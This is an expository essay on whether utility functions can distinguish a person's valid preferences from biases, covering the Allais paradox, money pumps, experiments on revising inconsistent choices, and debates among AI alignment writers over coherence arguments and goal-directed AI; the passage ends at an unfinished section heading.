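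### Objections from the thread

One objector pointed out that a utility function that described Freeman would include his biases, although he had said that it picked out his valid preferences. Freeman replied that the function wasn't a complete description, because describing how he thinks would also require his beliefs, some of them possibly false. Elsewhere in the exchange he mentioned his planning heuristics, which reasoning can change. His model of a person therefore contains wants, beliefs and methods of planning, and a bias can be a fault in the beliefs or the methods. The objector said that this still didn't explain the difference between preferences and biases. That seems right, because Freeman had listed the parts of a person without saying how to tell which of them is responsible for a given choice.

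*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, another LessWrong post, shows what happens if one ignores the problem. It looks for the simplest utility function that would make a perfect optimiser, a program that pursues any goal as well as possible, behave like a human. Since the optimiser has no faults, the utility function must account for all human faults. An AI that adopted this function would deliberately pursue confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what we already believe) as if we valued it.

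The post's first remedy is to give the optimiser every known human bias before looking for the function, so that the function no longer has to account for them. Any bias that researchers miss will end up in the function, perhaps permanently. Listing the biases also requires someone to have already separated them from preferences. To compile the list, researchers could pay people to pursue simple, known goals under intense surveillance and see where they go wrong. The author doubts this would be practical, since a complete model might require more evidence than anyone could collect.

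*Preferences and biases, the information argument* points out that we can fully explain human behaviour by assuming that "humans are always fully rational" and always do what they want, in which case nobody has any biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine how to divide it into goals and planning. Favouring simpler explanations, as Freeman's design does, doesn't solve the problem.

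Another complaint was that Freeman's definition of preference was "clearly arbitrary and possibly unempirical". This was awkward for Freeman because he had been criticising how moral philosophers use words. Although he is entitled to define a term for his own purposes, his definition makes it impossible for an argument to change anyone's preferences, regardless of what happens when people actually argue.

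Freeman gave the example of Joe, who designs an efficient gas chamber and wants to show it to his friends. When someone tells him that people could use it for mass murder, he hides the design. Joe has learned something about the consequences of sharing it, and he was against mass murder all along. An opponent offered a harder case, the argument that anyone who approves of women's rights should approve of gay rights. Freeman couldn't think of a plausible system of reasoning in which this was valid, and said that gay people should have rights because they want them. But people sometimes extend a principle to a new group without learning anything new about consequences. Freeman has to say either that they were confused or that they had no real preference beforehand. Neither is very plausible for everyone who has changed their mind this way.

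The commenter who had asked the original question raised the most damaging objection, that Freeman's preferences did not handle uncertainty properly unless he was "some kind of mutant" who didn't suffer from scope insensitivity (caring little more about a large number of victims than about a small one) and related biases. Someone would first have to extrapolate a coherent set of preferences from the ones he had, and in that step the distinction between bias and valid preference became "both important and very arbitrary". If this is right, no utility function produces all of a real person's preferences. Someone has to construct one, and in doing so decide which of the person's preferences to leave out.

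### When fit and coherence disagree

Freeman first required coherence, meaning that a person's preferences must conform to the axioms of expected utility theory. When someone asked what made the utility function valid, he appealed to fit, meaning how well the function describes what the person does. These criteria correspond to two claims that one can accept independently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists them as separate theses: that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that people approximately maximise a utility function.

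The traveller's answers about lotteries show how the two criteria can conflict. She first said that Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, which puts Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale where Cardiff is 1 and Amsterdam is 0. If she then prefers an even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok to a 90 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 10 per cent chance of Amsterdam, then by the standard of coherence she has made a mistake somewhere.

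Suppose we only want to describe her choices. We could add a rule that she takes 0.1 off the value of any lottery that might send her to Amsterdam, however small the chance. Her first answer then makes Bangkok worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. The even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825, and the other lottery is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so both of her answers fit. If the rule also predicted her choices between dozens of other lotteries, it would be an excellent compression of her behaviour, and we would have good reason to say that she dislikes risking Amsterdam as well as being there.

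So her choice of the even lottery is a valid preference if we judge by fit, but may be a bias if we judge by coherence. Freeman's first answer excludes the extra rule, because the 0.1 depends on the lottery she faces, not on the city where she ends up. The amendment that builds the proper way into the utility function would allow the rule.

Peter's review of the 2007 design has the same conflict over Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. Freeman wanted his AI not to be swayed by such possibilities in ordinary decisions. Peter objected that humans have a poor record of reasoning about very small probabilities, so if a rational AI disagreed with them about the wager, the humans were more likely to be wrong. But he also expected the AI to learn what people want from their behaviour, which includes how they respond to small probabilities.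 He may well be right to trust behaviour on most subjects and expected utility on this one, but he would need a reason for switching that doesn't depend on which answer he likes.

### The proposal as an idealisation

The proposal is more convincing as a deliberately simplified model of a person than as a claim about what is in her head. In another discussion, Freeman argued that an AI can do what people want only if it models them as wanting something, which means ascribing utility functions to them. He said he would welcome a better alternative but would not accept giving up.

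He was too quick to assume that wanting something requires a utility function, since a person can want many things without being able to rank them all. But he was right that anyone who acts for other people needs some way of choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. A trustee who invests money for a child has to decide how much risk to take. If she follows a single utility function, her decisions will at least not undo one another. Writing the function down also forces her to state her assumptions about what the child will want, so other people can criticise them.

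The procedure also helps find errors that people are glad to have corrected. The traveller would want to know that the station is to the south. She might also want to know that her answers about lotteries conflict, even if nobody can say which is wrong, because she may decide to withdraw one of them.

The closer a person's choices already are to fitting a utility function, the more we can trust the idealisation. Suppose she answers a hundred questions about lotteries, one utility function accounts for 98 of her answers, and she takes back the other two as soon as someone points them out. It would be pedantic to deny that the function describes what she wants. If the best function accounts for only 60, other functions will probably account for nearly as many but leave out different answers. Choosing between those functions means deciding which of her answers to treat as mistakes.

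## When two choices conflict, which one is the mistake?

If no utility function fits both choices, at least one of them is a bias by the standard of coherence. In the best-known cases, however, changing either choice would remove the conflict.

### The Allais paradox

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais presented some choices between gambles to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing an axiomatic theory of rational choice. Savage's answers violated his own theory. His 1954 book discusses a version with four gambles. We can picture each one as a draw from the same 100 numbered tickets:

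| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, since it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is five times as large.

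Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have a utility function u for which

u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.89u(500,000) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(500,000) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

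0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(500,000).

This is the reverse of what the preference for Gamble 1 required, so no utility function over sums of money fits both choices. Together, the choices violate the independence axiom, under which the outcomes two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. If we cover up that column, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4.

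Changing either choice would resolve the conflict. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $2,500,000 has a utility of 1. Someone for whom $500,000 has a utility of 0.95 should choose Gambles 1 and 3, because 0.11 × 0.95 = 0.1045, which is more than 0.10. Someone for whom it has a utility of 0.8 should choose Gambles 2 and 4, because 0.11 × 0.8 is only 0.088. Both people are coherent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that expected utility theory provides no grounds for calling one pattern more rational than the other.

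Savage decided to keep Gamble 1 and switch from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He reasoned that only tickets 1–11 mattered, so both choices came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He thought this step had a claim to be objective. But he answered the question from personal taste, and someone with different tastes could have followed the same reasoning to Gambles 2 and 4.

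Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable and needed no correction. One defense is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 is a worse outcome than just winning nothing. If so, the utilities above leave out that difference.

### Coffee mugs and snacks

In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and each of a range of sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. The usual explanation is that losing something feels worse than gaining the same thing feels good.

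Since each student answered only one version, nobody contradicted themselves. But the experimenters assigned students at random, so a typical student would probably have valued the mug more as an owner than as a chooser. Suppose a student would take $5 rather than a mug, but would refuse to sell the same mug for $5 once she had it. Both times she is choosing between going home with the mug and going home with the $5, and a utility function over future world-states can't rank each above the other. Infante and colleagues find it hard to see how being told that you own a mug could be a good reason to value it twice as much. Even so, we still don't know whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. Looking up the price in a shop wouldn't settle it either, unless she only wants the mug in order to resell it.

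Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later, either just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The workers also made their choice at one of these two times of day. For a given delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple. Their hunger when they chose seems to have affected what they ordered for the following week.

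Finding out who predicted their future hunger better wouldn't settle which choice was the mistake, because even a perfect forecast of someone's hunger doesn't determine whether she should have the apple or the Mars bar. Who predicted better probably depends on when the snack was due. If it was due after lunch, the hungry workers probably expected to want it more than they would. If it was due in the late afternoon, those who had just eaten may have underestimated how hungry they would be.

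Some conflicts are easier to settle. Infante and colleagues mention energy companies that sell exactly the same product at different tariffs. Customers often don't choose the cheapest one, and it seems fair to call this a mistake because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking anyone's opinion. We can't rank mugs against money, or apples against Mars bars, in the same way.

### The money pump

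If we can't tell which choice is wrong, it is tempting to leave both alone. The main argument against doing so is that incoherent preferences can cost people money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a story about an academic in 1955 who is considering three contracts:

- Contract A: full professor, $5,000
- Contract B: associate professor, $5,500
- Contract C: assistant professor, $6,000

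She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title is worth $500 to her. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. She already has contract A. The dean hints that he could change it to C, and she slips him $20. She pays him another $20 to change C to B, and another $20 to change B back to A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

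This suggests that something is wrong with her three preferences taken together, but reversing any one of them would stop the pump. If she decides that a full professorship is worth the lost $1,000, her ranking becomes A, B, C. If she decides that $500 is worth more than the step from associate to full professor, it becomes B, C, A. If she decides the same about the step from assistant to associate, it becomes C, A, B. The dean's $60 gives her a reason to change at least one of these preferences, but no reason to change one rather than another.

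She could also avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If she knows what the dean will offer, she can see that taking B would lead her to buy back A and end up $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, devised a sequence that works even on people who think ahead. In terms of the contracts, the dean announces all his offers in advance. He will first offer to let her sign A immediately for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that, C for free. If she turns down everything, she keeps A for free. Suppose she would happily pay $20 to have A rather than B. She reasons backwards:

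1. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
2. The offer of B is therefore really a choice between B and C, and she would take B.
3. The first offer is therefore really a choice between B and A less $20, so she pays.

She has paid $20 for something she could have kept by saying no three times. Earlier pumps of this kind depended on people continuing to trust their own rationality even after choosing irrationally. This one does not, because the rational choice at each step ends the sequence.

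Gustafsson builds a similar trap for people with Allais's preferences. In a version adapted to Savage's gambles, a woman gets Gamble 3 if a coin lands heads and Gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer offers to swap Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, if she pays $200. Since she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, she will pay whichever way the coin lands.

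Before the toss, however, she has a 5 per cent chance of $2,500,000, a 50 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. She can see that the exchanges will cost her $200 without changing these odds, so if the dealer offers to cancel them for $100, she accepts. She could have kept the same gamble for free by refusing every offer. As with the contracts, she can avoid the loss by changing either of her preferences.

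### Sticking to a plan

One reply is that the professor should decide at the start to refuse everything and stick to that decision. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute person, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. It also questions whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational.

Gustafsson thinks resoluteness of this kind is irrational. When the dean makes his last offer, the professor can have either A or C, and she prefers C. Gustafsson argues that her earlier plan gives her no reason to take the contract she likes less. This assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, not on missed opportunities. That rule is plausible, but someone who keeps to her plan ends up $20 better off than someone who follows the rule.

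Another reply is that a real professor would notice what was happening and change her preferences. Gustafsson can agree, since he is arguing that she ought to change them.

### When there is no ranking

The argument is less convincing against people who violate completeness because they don't rank some of their options. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses a choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, where it seems reasonable not to judge either career at least as good as the other. This differs from indifference, because an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer would settle the choice for a graduate who was indifferent, but may well not settle it for one who has no ranking.

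Suppose someone has an offer from a law firm. She exchanges it for a place in an orchestra, and then exchanges that for the same law job with $1,000 less pay. Neither exchange went against her preferences, but she now has a worse version of the offer she started with. But she could just as easily have kept the orchestra place, and Gustafsson concedes that this isn't a plausible way to exploit her.

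He therefore constructs a longer sequence in which caution leads her to lose money. Applied to the two careers, it goes like this:

1. She can take the law job at $1,000 less, or continue.
2. She can take the law job at $2,000 less, or continue.
3. She can take the orchestra job at full pay, or continue.
4. She must choose between the law job at full pay and the orchestra job at $1,000 less.

At step 4 she might take either job, so continuing past step 3 could leave her with the orchestra job at reduced pay. It couldn't get her anything she prefers to the orchestra job at full pay, so she would take that at step 3. Step 2 is then a choice between the orchestra job at full pay and the law job at $2,000 less, and she might take either because she doesn't rank them. Continuing past step 1 could therefore leave her with the law job at $2,000 less, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers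 to the law job at $1,000 less. So she takes the law job at $1,000 less at step 1, although she could have had it at full pay by always continuing.

Critics answer that the graduate could refuse to take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In an online exchange with one of them, Gustafsson objected that an option she could have chosen earlier should not concern her now. This objection seems weaker here than in the professor's case. To keep to her plan, the professor had to take a contract she liked less than another available one. The graduate only has to use her memory to decide between two jobs she doesn't rank, so the rule never requires her to act against a preference.

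Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, also defend people who don't rank everything. They analyse cases like the extra $1,000 that doesn't settle the choice of career, and conclude that these cases need not be a problem for rational choice. They even suggest that such cases are a problem only if the person's preferences are complete.

The graduate who exchanges law for music, and then music for a worse-paid law job, may never have had a preference between the two careers. If so, an observer who infers preferences from her choices would be wrong to conclude that her preferences are circular and that one of them must be a bias. Similarly, if the student with the mug has never thought about what a mug is worth to her, she may have made up both prices on the spot, and there may be no true value for either price to match.

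### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Perhaps we should let people decide which choice was the mistake. Savage did this when he reversed his preference and wrote, "I have corrected an error."

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 subjects a version of Allais's problem with hypothetical prizes, then showed them arguments for the behaviour they had not chosen and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern.

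Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück, who could win real money. At first, 87 complied with the axiom and 60 violated it. These 60 then read an argument for Savage's position, and 32 of them changed their choices to comply. The other 87 read an argument for Allais's position, and 31 of them switched to the pattern he had defended. In the end, 61 people violated the axiom, one more than at first.

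Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result much closer to Savage's. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they would like used to make choices for them. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six, the controls, were their opposites. For example, under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C would be given C over A. On average, about 85 per cent of subjects selected each axiom and about 10 per cent selected each control.

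The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't. When someone's choices conflicted with a rule she had selected, the experimenters showed her both and explained the conflict in neutral language. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule violated | Number of violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
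|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people either gave up the rule and also changed their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

Allais's pattern most directly violates branch independence, the condition that if two lotteries share a part, replacing it with a different shared part should not reverse anyone's preference between them. People responded to more than half of the 22 violations of this condition by changing their choices, and to none by giving up the rule, though 22 is a small number. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but warn against generalising too far.

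Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design made the axioms look too attractive, because almost any sensible rule looks good next to an absurd one. They removed the controls, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let people revise all their relevant choices, whether or not these conflicted with a rule they had selected. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances, because people might want to avoid regretting their choices.

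One of their problems offers these two lotteries:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 only 38 per cent. Anyone who cares only about the odds should therefore choose Lottery 1. But someone who chooses it has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing and seeing that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 per cent of 90 subjects chose Lottery 2.

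Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and endorsed it in the end. They called it intentional if she kept violating the axiom and finally rejected it. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, and intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except the rule that favours Lottery 1. They could classify about half of the subjects. Of these, 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent made only mistakes, and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one axiom.

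### Does a revision show that the first choice was an error?

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's revised choices better reflect what they want, because when revising they have all the information they had the first time and also see how their choices relate to the rule. This is reasonable up to a point. A person who considers several choices together can notice conflicts she would otherwise miss, and nobody told these subjects which side of a conflict to give up.

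But learning about a conflict is different from learning a fact. The warranty buyers who would pay less after learning how often washing machines break had been wrong about that fact. The people choosing between lotteries knew all the odds from the start. They learned that they couldn't keep both their choices and the rule, which is a reason to change one of them but not evidence about which one.

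The controls suggest that some people will change their choices to fit almost any rule they have agreed to. Even in the laboratory, they did so for 20 per cent of the conflicts with controls. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence and its opposite on 500 people online. Independence was selected by 75 per cent and its opposite by 25 per cent, but for both rules, people who violated the rule changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices than to give up independence, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. If people changed their choices to fit independence simply because they saw their error, we would expect the more reflective people to do it more.

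Some revisions may have resolved doubts rather than corrected mistakes. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all. Someone nearly indifferent between two lotteries may be glad of a rule that decides for her, even if neither choice would have been wrong.

Humphrey and Kruse's results are the clearest sign that new influences matter. If every revision corrected an error, the 32 people who came to accept the axiom had been wrong to violate it, and the 31 who adopted Allais's pattern had been wrong to comply with it. That is possible, since the two groups may have had different tastes. But each person read only the argument against their original choice, so we don't know how many would have kept that choice after reading both arguments. A better test would show everyone both arguments, in random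 order, and ask them again a month later with new gambles. If someone reversed the same choice regardless of which argument they read last, and also avoided it in the new gambles, we could fairly call it a mistake by their own standards.

Even then, a revision may create a preference instead of uncovering one. Suppose the student hears about both prices for her mug, thinks it over and settles on $5. From then on she buys below that price and sells above it, so her choices no longer conflict. We can now respect her valuation, but the mug may not have been worth $5 to her all along.

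## What counts as a world-state?

Two choices conflict only if they are about the same options. A student might choose $5 over a mug, but refuse to sell the mug for $5 once she owns it. Her choices conflict if going home with the mug is the same outcome both times. But if we treat keeping a mug she already owned and picking a mug as different outcomes, her choices fit into a single ranking.

Whether a choice counts as a bias under the utility-function proposal depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Freeman assigned utility to future world-states, which leave out how things came to be as they are. The alternative is to assign it to world-histories, which describe a whole course of events, including who did what and why.

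### What a world-state leaves out

If utility depends only on the final state, two histories that end in the same state must be equally good. Suppose a woman promises her dying uncle that she will sing a hymn at his grave, and nobody else hears the promise. A century later, the world may be the same whether or not she sang. A ranking of final states can't represent her preference for keeping the promise.

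Many other wishes also depend on how an outcome came about. The residents who want the last thief to suffer want it because of what he did, though a guilty man's pain can be the same as an innocent man's. An athlete may want to win without cheating, even if no test would ever catch her. A father may want to teach his daughter to swim himself, even though she would swim just as well if an instructor taught her.

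A world-state contains traces of the past in everyone's memories and records, but those traces aren't what these people care about. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo mentions someone who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had already played the rest. Ngo's own example is wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In any given year there may be no reliable record of who read it earlier, so no single state shows whether the writer succeeded. Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules or care about virtue are better described as caring about histories, and that almost everyone does this to some extent.

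If the laws of physics are reversible, a world-state that exactly describes every particle today contains enough information to work out the past. Ranking states would then amount to ranking histories and, as Ngo points out, would have all the same problems.

### A coin toss and an apple

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to expected utility theory on grounds of fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. The doctor is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. Whatever utilities she assigns to the two outcomes, the expected utility of the toss is their average, and an average can't be higher than both.

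The doctor's preference for the coin toss breaks the independence axiom. If we replace "Ben gets it" with "Ann gets it" in the toss, Ann is certain to get the kidney. The doctor likes the two outcomes equally, so by independence the replacement should make no difference to her. Few people would say she is making a mistake. She wants both patients to have a chance, which isn't included in a description of who ends up with the kidney.

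The economist Amartya Sen gave an example that involves no risk. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing, and out of politeness she has nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) explains that this violates most of the standard consistency conditions on choice. One of them is Sen's own condition alpha: if someone chooses an option from a set, she should also choose it from any subset that contains it. The guest chooses an apple when there are two, but if we remove the other apple, she switches to nothing.

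In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. His choice also depends on an extra option, but because he learns something about his host from it. Freeman's procedure can handle this case by separating out the man's beliefs, since he never wanted tea with a cocaine user. The guest learns nothing about apples from seeing a second one and is following a rule about manners.

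In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. This is a serious objection to the proposal if we want to use consistency to find out which values are valid. Freeman could reply that he meant complete world-states. Taking the last apple leaves an empty basket, while taking one of two leaves an apple for somebody else. These are different states, so the guest's choices don't conflict. The reply works, but it also shows how easily we can remove a conflict by describing the states in a little more detail.

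### Redescribing outcomes

We can justify the doctor's preference for the toss by including the procedure in the outcome. If a patient receiving the kidney after a fair toss has a utility of 1, and a patient receiving it without one has a utility of 0.8, then the toss has an expected utility of 1 and the doctor is right to prefer it.

Regret can do the same for Allais's gambles. Take the person for whom $500,000 had a utility of 0.8, $2,500,000 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. She should have chosen Gambles 2 and 4. Now suppose that winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 is worse for her than just winning nothing, and give it −1.5. Gamble 2 is then worth

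0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (−1.5) = 0.797,

which is slightly less than the 0.8 she gets from Gamble 1. Gamble 4 is still worth 0.1 and Gamble 3 is still worth 0.088. Both of her choices now maximise expected utility.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, whose preferences are circular. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he would go to the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. The circle disappears if we split staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice's ranking, from best to worst, is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountains, and home with cowardice.

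Maurice seems reasonable enough. Filipović then introduces Herb, whose only aim in buying shares is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen. But he also prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his circle disappears too. The same trick works for any circle of preferences, so if it is always allowed, nobody can violate transitivity.

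Ngo points out that nobody ever returns to quite the same state, since they are at least a little older and have new memories. Most people would call it inconsistent to refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later. Strictly speaking, the two offers lead to different states, because only the second leads to one in which you have an ice cream and remember refusing one. Complete world-states are therefore so detailed that no two choices need ever conflict, yet they are still too narrow to account for the woman who made a promise, because they omit the past.

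### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

With world-histories, we can prove that there is nothing left to call a bias. Take any person and write down her policy, which is a list of what she would do in every situation she could reach. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

- u(history) = 1 if, at every point in that history, she does what her policy specifies;
- u(history) = 0 otherwise.

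If she follows her policy, she gets a history worth 1 whatever chance and other people do, so her expected utility is 1. No history is worth more than 1, so no other policy could have a higher expected utility. She therefore maximises expected utility, and since we assumed nothing about her policy, so does everyone.

For the professor with the three contracts, this function gives 1 to the history in which she pays the dean $60 and ends up where she started. For the traveller looking for a station that is to the south, it gives 1 to walking north. Her false belief isn't needed to explain her choice, because the function treats walking north as what she wanted. One LessWrong commenter called such a function the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

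In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah gives a version that awards 1 for each step of the policy. He says the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still constrains someone who already has beliefs about probabilities and a ranking of outcomes. But most of its axioms concern lotteries. If we only see an agent choose one history over another, with no probabilities involved, the only constraint left is transitivity, which we can always satisfy by ranking the chosen history higher. Shah finds the theorem more interesting when the outcomes are world-states, but a utility function over world-states can't capture everything we care about.

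Restricting utility functions to world-states still doesn't exclude every trivial one. Someone who is indifferent between all world-states maximizes their utility whatever they do. We could rule out functions with too much indifference, but Ngo notes that deciding how much is too much makes the test subjective.

### The dispute over coherence and goals

Shah was answering the argument that an AI much more intelligent than humans would make no inconsistent choices that we could notice, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. On this argument, such maximisers are dangerous because they pursue their goals at everyone else's expense. Shah replied that a constantly twitching robot is also a maximiser of expected utility, and so is a program that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither has any goals in the ordinary sense, so fitting a utility function can't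 be evidence that a system has a dangerous goal.

Ngo compares the two kinds of outcome using Yudkowsky's example of incoherence. An agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. It has wasted $150 if its preferences are about which city it is in, but if they are about histories, it may like travelling in circles. Ngo thinks that histories describe human values better, but that using them makes every observed sequence of actions coherent. He later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used in this comparison, but still stood by the broad argument.

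Yudkowsky thinks this objection misses the point. Developers train AI systems in environments that reward later results, and a system that goes round in circles will score badly. Evolution shaped animals in much the same way, which is why most of them behave as though they had ranked desires. This is a good reason to expect future systems to care about results, but it depends on facts about training and evolution. Shah argued that no one could derive a system's goals from the axioms, and he had never denied that people might build systems with goals.

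Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest role for coherence, as a constraint on how behaviour combines with the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has. If the traveller in California really wants to be in San Francisco with as much money as possible, its trip was a mistake, even though the trip would be optimal under some other utility function. This seems right, and it is what people usually mean when they call each other inconsistent. But as a commenter objected, Grace doesn't say how to identify those preferences except by the outcomes that the agent's behaviour tends to favour.

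People can answer questions about hypothetical choices, and Shah later agreed that fitting a utility function is no longer trivial if we know what an agent would do across a wide range of such choices. The proof above starts from a policy, which is what someone would do in each situation she could reach. A policy doesn't include her answers to questions like "Would you rather have this history for certain or an even chance of those two?", and those answers could still violate the axioms.

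Another commenter suggested limiting the outcomes themselves by treating two histories as one outcome unless some process in our world that selects between agents is likely to distinguish them. Almost no process will select a robot for twitching in one random pattern rather than another, so this rule excludes the utility function that rewards its exact pattern. The rule is useful for predicting what AI systems will be like, but less useful for judging people, because evolution and teachers could both select for habits we want to call biases.

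### Broome's rule

Broome's own remedy was to count two outcomes as distinct only when they differ in a way that "makes it rational to have a preference between ...", as Filipović quotes him. He calls such a difference a justifier. If no justifier separates two outcomes, a rational person must be indifferent between them.

For Broome, a justifier has to affect how good the outcome is. If staying at home is cowardly when Maurice could have gone to the mountains, the cowardice makes that outcome worse, so he may rank it separately from staying at home when he couldn't have gone. Likewise, the doctor may distinguish a kidney given by a fair toss from one given outright, if fairness makes an outcome better. Herb presumably has no justifier, since the fact that Volkswagen was also for sale doesn't make a share in Fiat any worse.

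These verdicts are sensible, but they don't follow from the axioms. Testing for coherence was supposed to let us avoid judging anyone's preferences one at a time. On that approach, Hausman's Peter may prefer mouse droppings to carrots, as long as the rest of his preferences fit. Broome's rule requires us to decide whether it is reasonable to mind cowardice, unfairness or the presence of Volkswagen before we can tell what the outcomes are, and we need the outcomes before we can check the axioms. Broome himself used this problem to argue that practical rationality requires more than consistency. But if valid preferences are supposed to be simply those that derive from a utility function, the problem means that someone has to judge which preferences are reasonable before the test can start.

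The judgement isn't always easy either. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice chooses the mountains over staying at home because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching one after refusing to go. If feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat shouldn't count too. If it doesn't, Maurice might well ask why he should ignore a feeling that would spoil his evening.

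Bossert and Suzumura's treatment of the apple has a similar difficulty. They add a list of choices that a norm forbids, such as taking the apple when it is the only one, and require the guest's choice to be at least as good as every option that the norm allows. This makes her consistent, and it works for any norm that allows at least one option in each situation. That includes a norm that forbids everything except what she actually chose, so the method could make her consistent whatever she did. It is useful once we know which norms she follows, but it doesn't help us find them.

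### Asking about imaginary choices

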